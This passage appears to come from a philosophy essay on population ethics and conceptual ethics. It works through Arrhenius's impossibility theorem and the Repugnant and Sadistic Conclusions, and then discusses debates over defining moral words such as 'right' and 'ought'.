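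The average avoids this but can favor adding miserable lives. Parfit imagined a hell in which nearly everyone's life is much worse than nothing, and tyrants promise to make any new children suffer slightly less. Having the children would raise the average, so by this standard it would make things better. The average also leads to what Arrhenius calls the *Sadistic Conclusion*, that it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones. If 100 people are at level 10, adding 100 people at level 9 lowers the average to 9.5, while adding one person at level −10 lowers it only to about 9.8.

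Critical levels have the same problem. If the critical level is 2, adding thirteen people at level 1, whose lives are worth living, reduces a population's value by 13, while adding one person at level −10 reduces it by only 12. A critical level also doesn't prevent numbers from outweighing quality. Each person at level 2.1 adds 0.1, so 8,001 such people are better than 100 people at level 10. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) notes that this may not seem very repugnant if the critical level is high enough, but calls a high critical level a double-edged sword. Raising it means that more people with decent lives count as making the world worse.

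Several theorists have looked for a compromise between the total and the average. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng multiplied average welfare by a number that grows with the size of the population but levels off:

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹, where k is between 0 and 1

In Arrhenius's example, k is 0.9 and there is one person at level 100. If we add two people at level 1, the average is 34 and the value is 2.71 × 34, or about 92. If we add one person at level −1, the average is 49.5 and the value is 1.9 × 49.5, or about 94. So Ng's rule also implies the Sadistic Conclusion. Kamaga finds that, under a mild condition, every compromise in a wide class implies the Sadistic Conclusion if it avoids the Repugnant one. Stefánsson objects that, with plausible figures for the number and welfare of all the people who ever live, two leading compromises come out nearly the same as the total.

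The philosopher Theodore Sider described a rule that gives the best-off person's welfare full weight, the next person's a weight of k, the next k², and so on. If k is 0.5, two people at welfare level 10 are worth 10 + 5 = 15, while one at 12 and one at 7 are worth 12 + 3.5 = 15.5. The unequal pair ranks higher even though it has less total welfare. Sider rejected the rule for this sort of reason.

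### Arrhenius's theorem

Arrhenius proved that nobody will find a compromise that avoids all of these problems. No ranking of populations by welfare alone can meet the following six conditions:

- *Dominance*: if two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- *Addition*: if it is bad to add some people who are all worse off than the existing ones, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
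- *Limited priority for the badly off*: there is some number n such that adding n excellent lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding n + 1 lives barely worth living.
- *No Repugnant Conclusion*: some population of equally excellent lives is such that no population of lives barely worth living is better.
- *No Sadistic Conclusion*: adding people with bad lives is never better than adding people with good lives.
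- *No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion*: a population in which everyone is equally well off is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.

Arrhenius states the proof in general terms, but it is easier to follow with numbers. Let excellent lives be at level 1,000, lives barely worth living at levels 1 to 4, and a slightly bad life at level −1. Suppose 100 excellent lives are enough to satisfy the fourth condition, and n in the third condition is 10. The argument compares five populations.

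| Population | Its members | Why it is at least as good as the next one |
|---|---|---|
| P | 200,110 people at level 2 | Q is the same size but unequal, with an average of about 1.5 (no Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion). |
| Q | 110 at level 1,000 and 200,000 at level 1 | Both contain the 110. Q adds good lives to them and R adds a bad one (no Sadistic Conclusion). |
| R | 110 at level 1,000 and one at level −1 | Both contain 100 excellent lives. R adds ten more and one slightly bad life, while S adds eleven lives barely worth living (limited priority). |
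| S | 100 at level 1,000 and 11 at level 4 | See below. |
| T | 100 at level 1,000 and 200,010 at level 3 | |

Showing that S is at least as good as T takes more steps. By the fourth condition, the 100 excellent lives alone are at least as good as 200,110 people at level 4. That equal population is at least as good as T, which is the same size but unequal, with an average of about 3.5. So the 100 alone are at least as good as T. If S were worse than T, it would also be worse than the 100 alone, so adding the eleven people would be bad. By the addition condition, adding the 200,010 people, who are more numerous and worse off, would be at least as bad. T would then be no better than S, which contradicts the assumption that S is worse.

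The rows of the table, taken in order, imply that P is at least as good as T. But both contain 200,110 people, and everyone in T is above level 2, so by dominance T is better than P. The six conditions therefore can't all be true.

One way out is to deny that we can always compare two populations. The step from "no population of lives barely worth living is better than these 100" to "these 100 are at least as good as any such population" fails if some populations are neither better than, worse than, nor as good as others. Arrhenius doubts that denying comparability helps someone who thinks only welfare matters. They would have to explain why a population of excellent lives can't be compared with one of very poor lives, when the welfare of individuals can be compared. Incomparability is easier to believe if other values, such as liberty, matter too.

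Another response is to accept Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, answers this response with a theorem that doesn't assume that the conclusion is false or that all populations are comparable. It instead assumes a condition slightly stronger than rejecting the *Very Repugnant Conclusion*. On that conclusion, a population of excellent lives can be worse than one with any number of terrible lives, as long as the second also has enough lives barely worth living. Ranking populations by total well-being implies this conclusion too. For example, 100 people at level −1,000 and 200,001 people at level 1 have a total of 100,001, while 100 people at level 1,000 have a total of only 100,000. Someone might accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion because they think suffering matters more than happiness.

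### How much weight does one judgement deserve?

Measuring how well a definition fits our judgements can't settle which judgement to give up, since each choice fits some of them and not others. One candidate is the judgement that the Repugnant Conclusion is unacceptable. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 researchers, including Ng, Greaves and Broome, agreed that a theory can imply the conclusion and still be adequate. They also agreed that the fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other properties matter and may prove decisive. They took no position on whether the conclusion is true, or on whether avoiding it counts in a theory's favour.

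They reached this agreement by different routes:

- Our intuition may be unreliable. We can't picture billions of lives, we are bad at adding up many small amounts, we may imagine ourselves among the lucky few, and we may think of a life barely worth living as a bad one.
- The impossibility theorems may be good arguments *for* the conclusion, since they show what we would have to give up to avoid it.
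- The huge population could probably never exist, so theories that disagree about it might still agree about every real decision.
- "A life worth living" may have no meaning clear enough for the conclusion to be true or false.
- On some views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. If a life barely worth living is the best that each member of the huge population could have had, such a view may give no reason to prefer the smaller population.

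The signatories don't all accept each of these reasons, since someone who thinks the conclusion has no clear meaning can't also regard the theorems as good evidence that it is true. Despite their quite different views, they all think one test has had too much influence, but they don't agree on what should replace it.

Some of them also argue that the test doesn't separate theories as well as people suppose, because even the average has repugnant implications once we count people whose lives we can't affect. Suppose 1,000 people in the past lived at level −10. If we add ten people at level 100, the average for everyone who ever lives is about −8.9. If we instead add 100,000 people at level 1, it is about 0.9. Judged by the average, adding the larger group is better, even though their lives are much worse. A defender of the average could leave past people out, but that would be a different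 definition and would need its own defence.

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, had gone further than the statement. He accepts the conclusion and thinks our intuition against it is among the best candidates for rejection. Parfit also came to think part of his earlier reasoning was mistaken, because an implausible conclusion isn't enough to refute a strong argument. That seems right about a single implausible conclusion, but the premises of the strong arguments here are themselves intuitions about populations. Someone who distrusts intuitions about ten trillion people should probably also distrust those about adding 200,010 people at level 3.

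The statement did not end the debate. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, still describe the conclusion as apparently unacceptable, and as a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal, not only for utilitarians. Susumu Cato, who signed the statement, has also worked on the problem with Harada and Oshitani. They offer two further impossibility results and argue that people who deny that we must always produce the most welfare should take the conclusion seriously unless their principles are absolute.

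### Has an exact definition changed the subject?

A definition that has to contradict some of our firm judgements will differ in meaning from the word we started with. Carnap allowed for this, since similarity to the original concept was only one of his four tests for an explication. Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that an exact replacement often fails to answer the question someone asked. He imagined a man who says he wishes he understood the workings of the human heart and is given a physiology textbook. The book may be accurate, but he wasn't asking about physiology. Similarly, if Mira wonders whether it would be right to break their promise to Ana, and Leo tells her that breaking it would yield the most years of life, she may already know that and still wonder whether it would be right.

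In his reply, Carnap compared ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is handy for many jobs, though a special tool is better for some. A biologist who needs very thin slices of tissue uses a microtome. She still wants to cut something, so switching tools doesn't change the subject. W. V. Quine made a related point about explication in 1960. We pick out the uses that made an unclear word worth having, find a clear substitute that serves them, and disregard the word's other uses.

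This answer works if we know what we wanted the old word for. McPherson and Plunkett (2020), in *Conceptual Ethics and the Methodology of Normative Inquiry*, give two reasons to be cautious about Strawson's worry. One is that an ordinary concept can include things we don't care about. The philosopher Carrie Jenkins proposed that flirting has to be playful. If so, two people whose conduct suggests a romance may want to know whether they are flirting without caring whether they are being playful. They could use a new concept that left out playfulness and still be discussing what interested them.

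The other reason is that inquiry can change what people care about. Someone might start out wanting to know which acts are morally wrong, then study the history of the idea and decide that it mainly serves the interests of a ruling class. He might then want a different concept that keeps whatever was worth keeping in the old one. Strawson's worry depends on the original question being the right one.

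McPherson and Plunkett also give reasons to keep ordinary words. Children get a lot of guidance about what is fair in many different situations, and much of what they learn is hard to put into words. An adult can use this training when she asks "Is that fair?" but perhaps not when she asks whether an act meets a new technical standard. She may lose some of what she knew without noticing. An exact definition of "fair" could therefore make it harder for her to recognise unfairness, even if it made her reasoning easier to check.

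Another choice is between words that are easy to apply and words whose importance is clear. People can usually agree on whether an act is a betrayal, but not on how much that matters. The phrase "what I ought to do, all things considered" is hard to apply, but nobody who has concluded that he ought, all things considered, to treat the five needs to ask whether that matters to his decision. A definition that made "right" as easy to apply as "yearmost" might leave the pharmacist wondering, as Singer's Bill did, why he should care about what is right.

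A person can't rank definitions until she has decided what she wants from them. McPherson and Plunkett consider the view that the best concepts are those that serve the inquirer's aims. This view explains why a sociologist and a physicist should use different concepts, but some people have terrible aims. A pharmacist who wants an excuse to give scarce drugs to his friends could find a definition of "right" that serves this aim, and it wouldn't be a good definition. Another possibility is that some truths are more valuable to know than others, whatever anyone's aims. Or perhaps we should prefer concepts that help people with very different moral views reach an unforced agreement and live together in peace.

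The question of which definition of a moral word is better is itself a question about what is valuable. *Normative standards and the epistemology of conceptual ethics* (2022) argues that evaluating concepts is no easier or less mysterious than answering the old philosophical questions. If Leo and Mira disagree about whether reliability matters more than extra years, they will probably also disagree about whether a definition of "right" should reward reliability.

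### Arguing about how to use a word

People who argue about how to use a word rarely say so. In 2013 the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell described *metalinguistic negotiation*, in which each speaker uses a word in a certain way to recommend that use. One of their examples, from the philosopher Peter Ludlow, is an argument about whether the racehorse Secretariat was one of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Both sides know that he was a horse and how fast he ran. One side applies "athlete" to animals and the other doesn't, so each may be saying something true in its own sense of the word. They can still disagree about whether horses deserve the sort of admiration that goes with the word.

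The definition of "torture" has practical consequences because laws forbid torture and people condemn those who commit it. Suppose one person counts as torture any act that inflicts severe suffering to extract information, and another counts only acts that cause pain as intense as that of organ failure or death. They may agree about exactly what an interrogator did and both speak truly when one says "That was torture" and the other says "No, it wasn't". But which definition prevails will affect what interrogators may do and what happens to them afterwards.

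The licensing board that suspends pharmacists for allocating drugs "wrongly" is in a similar position. If its members disagreed only about what "wrongly" means, Chalmers would call their dispute verbal. Plunkett and Sundell argue that people may have good reasons to debate how to use a word.

Stevenson had described something similar in 1938, the *persuasive definition*, which gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its emotional force, in order to redirect people's attitudes. In his example, a community calls people "cultured" if they are widely read and know a lot about the arts, and everyone admires culture. Someone who values imagination more than reading then announces that the *true* meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity. If the others accept this, they will admire different people, and they may think they have only learned what culture really is.

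If Leo persuaded a town that "right" really means "yielding the most years of life", he might get its pharmacists to break promises without giving them any reason to. They would still feel that they must do what is right, but the definition would attach that feeling to different acts. It would be fairer for him to say openly that he wants people to save as many years of life as possible, and to explain why. Stevenson himself did not think persuasive definitions were always dishonest. He thought that anyone who chooses a definition for a strongly emotive word is pleading a cause, and some causes are good.

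Plunkett and Sundell's account differs from his mainly in the role it gives to reasons. People negotiating how to define "torture" can argue that a narrow definition would let interrogators inflict terrible suffering, or that a wide one would cover too many ordinary punishments. These arguments may move listeners, but listeners can also assess whether the arguments are good.

An obvious objection is that the speakers don't think they are discussing words. Mira would say she is talking about Ana and the promise, not about English. Critics such as Herman Cappelen argue that people who debate torture care about torture itself, and would find it strange to hear that their subject was the word.

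Plunkett and Sundell can answer that people often convey something about a word without noticing. If a newcomer asks what counts as tall among the local basketball players, someone may point to a player and say, "She's tall." The newcomer can already see the player's height, so she learns how the locals use "tall". The speaker used the word without talking about it, and might not say the remark was about language. Also, when people negotiate how to use "torture", they care about the word because of what happens to prisoners, so they are right to say that they care about prisoners.

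This is a good answer for words with fixed consequences, such as "torture" in a treaty or "wrongly" in the board's rules. It seems less convincing for "right" or "ought" when two people are deciding what to do. Mira could let Leo use "right" his way and still refuse to break the promise, so their argument can't have been only about how to use the word. It is simpler to say that they disagree about what to do than to say that they were negotiating about whichever word governs their actions, which would now be a different word.

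### Which "ought" ought we to use?

Anyone who asks how we *should* use a moral word is using another moral word, "should". The philosopher Matti Eklund developed this into a problem in his book *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), and *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (Eklund 2026) gives a short version. Suppose I know that I ought to do one thing but ought* to do something incompatible with it, where "ought*" expresses a different concept that is much like "ought". What do I do then?

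"Ought*" has the same *normative role* as "ought". McPherson's *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity* explains this role as roughly the part a word plays in deliberation and in criticising one another. When people judge that they ought* to do something, we expect them to be motivated to do it, and they criticise those who don't. Mira and Leo, by contrast, could apply a label like "right-2" without feeling any pressure to act. Eklund's problem arises if two words can share a normative role but apply to different acts. The pharmacists on Earth and Moral Twin Earth use two such words if the naturalists are right about what those words refer to.

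Suppose one town defines what people "ought" to do as whatever yields the most years of life, and the next town defines what people "ought*" to do as whatever breaks no promises. People in both towns use their word to guide their choices in the same way. A pharmacist who has lived in both towns faces Ana's case, where each of the five would gain 9 years. He knows that he ought to treat the five and ought* to treat Ana, and he wants to know which word to follow.

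If he asks "Ought I to do what I ought to do?", the answer is yes, but that is no more informative than Sidgwick's sham-axioms. If he asks "Ought* I to do what I ought to do?", the answer is no, because doing so would break his promise, which he also knew. He seems to have wanted to ask something else, but it is hard to express in words that don't belong to one town or the other. If he introduces a third word, "should", someone can ask why he should follow that one, which starts a regress.

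Eklund thinks this is a problem particularly for what he calls *ardent realism*. Ardent realists believe the pharmacist's further question has an objective answer that doesn't depend on which town he comes from. Eklund argues that the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane's work on normative pluralism, the idea that there are many such sets of concepts, raises in effect the same challenge.

One reply is that the problem can't arise because a word's normative role determines what it refers to. "Ought" and "ought*" have the same role, so they refer to the same thing, and the people in one of the towns are wrong about what they ought to do. This fits Horgan and Timmons's intuition that such communities really disagree. But the reply needs an explanation of how a role determines what a word refers to. The role consists of such things as motivating people and supporting criticism, which are the same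 in both towns and don't involve years or promises.

Lau distinguishes the theoretical question of which concepts are privileged from the practical question of which to choose, and suggests two options for someone still drawn to realism. The first is to accept that our own concepts are privileged and not try to explain why. Explanations have to stop somewhere, but people in the other town could claim the same privilege for their concepts, and neither claim would be better supported. The second is to be less ardent and accept that what is normative depends on one's perspective. Then the pharmacist from the first town and a pharmacist from the second might both be right, but this gives little help to a man who has lived in both towns.

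Followers of Stevenson could say that in the further question the pharmacist is asking himself what to do, not asking about a fact, and that he answers it by deciding. This explains why no true sentence about "ought" or "ought*" seems to end his uncertainty. The view gives up the objective answer that the ardent realist wanted, but Stevenson would have accepted that.

McPherson and Plunkett's reply depends on whether there is a most authoritative concept for making this choice. If there is, it makes sense to use it. If there isn't, whichever standard the pharmacist uses has no special authority over its rivals, and they conclude that arbitrary choice must play some part in the foundations. But they don't think moral inquiry has to wait until this is settled. They reject the hope of finding a method that nobody could doubt, or that everyone could follow whatever their starting beliefs, and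 they doubt that we need one to be reasonably confident in our conclusions. In *After Metaethics*, McPherson and Plunkett (2025) treat assessing our normative words and their possible alternatives as a continuing part of normative theory.

I think they are right that the regress doesn't prevent people from improving their concepts, because a concept can fail by its own standard. If pharmacists in the first town break so many promises that patients hoard drugs and more people die early, then by the town's own standard its people ought to stop using "ought" in everyday decisions and use "ought*" instead. The townspeople can find this out without first proving that years of life are what matters.

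The regress does harm the ardent realist's project, because passing its own test doesn't show that a concept is better than its rivals. If the hoarding never happens, using "ought" may meet the standard that "ought" sets, while using "ought*" meets the standard that "ought*" sets, because the people of the second town have promised one another to keep it. Neither town could then persuade the other without relying on a standard the other doesn't share. The pharmacist who knows both words can still look for an overlooked consideration that moves him, such as what Ana did because she relied on his promise. If he finds none, he may have to choose without a further reason.
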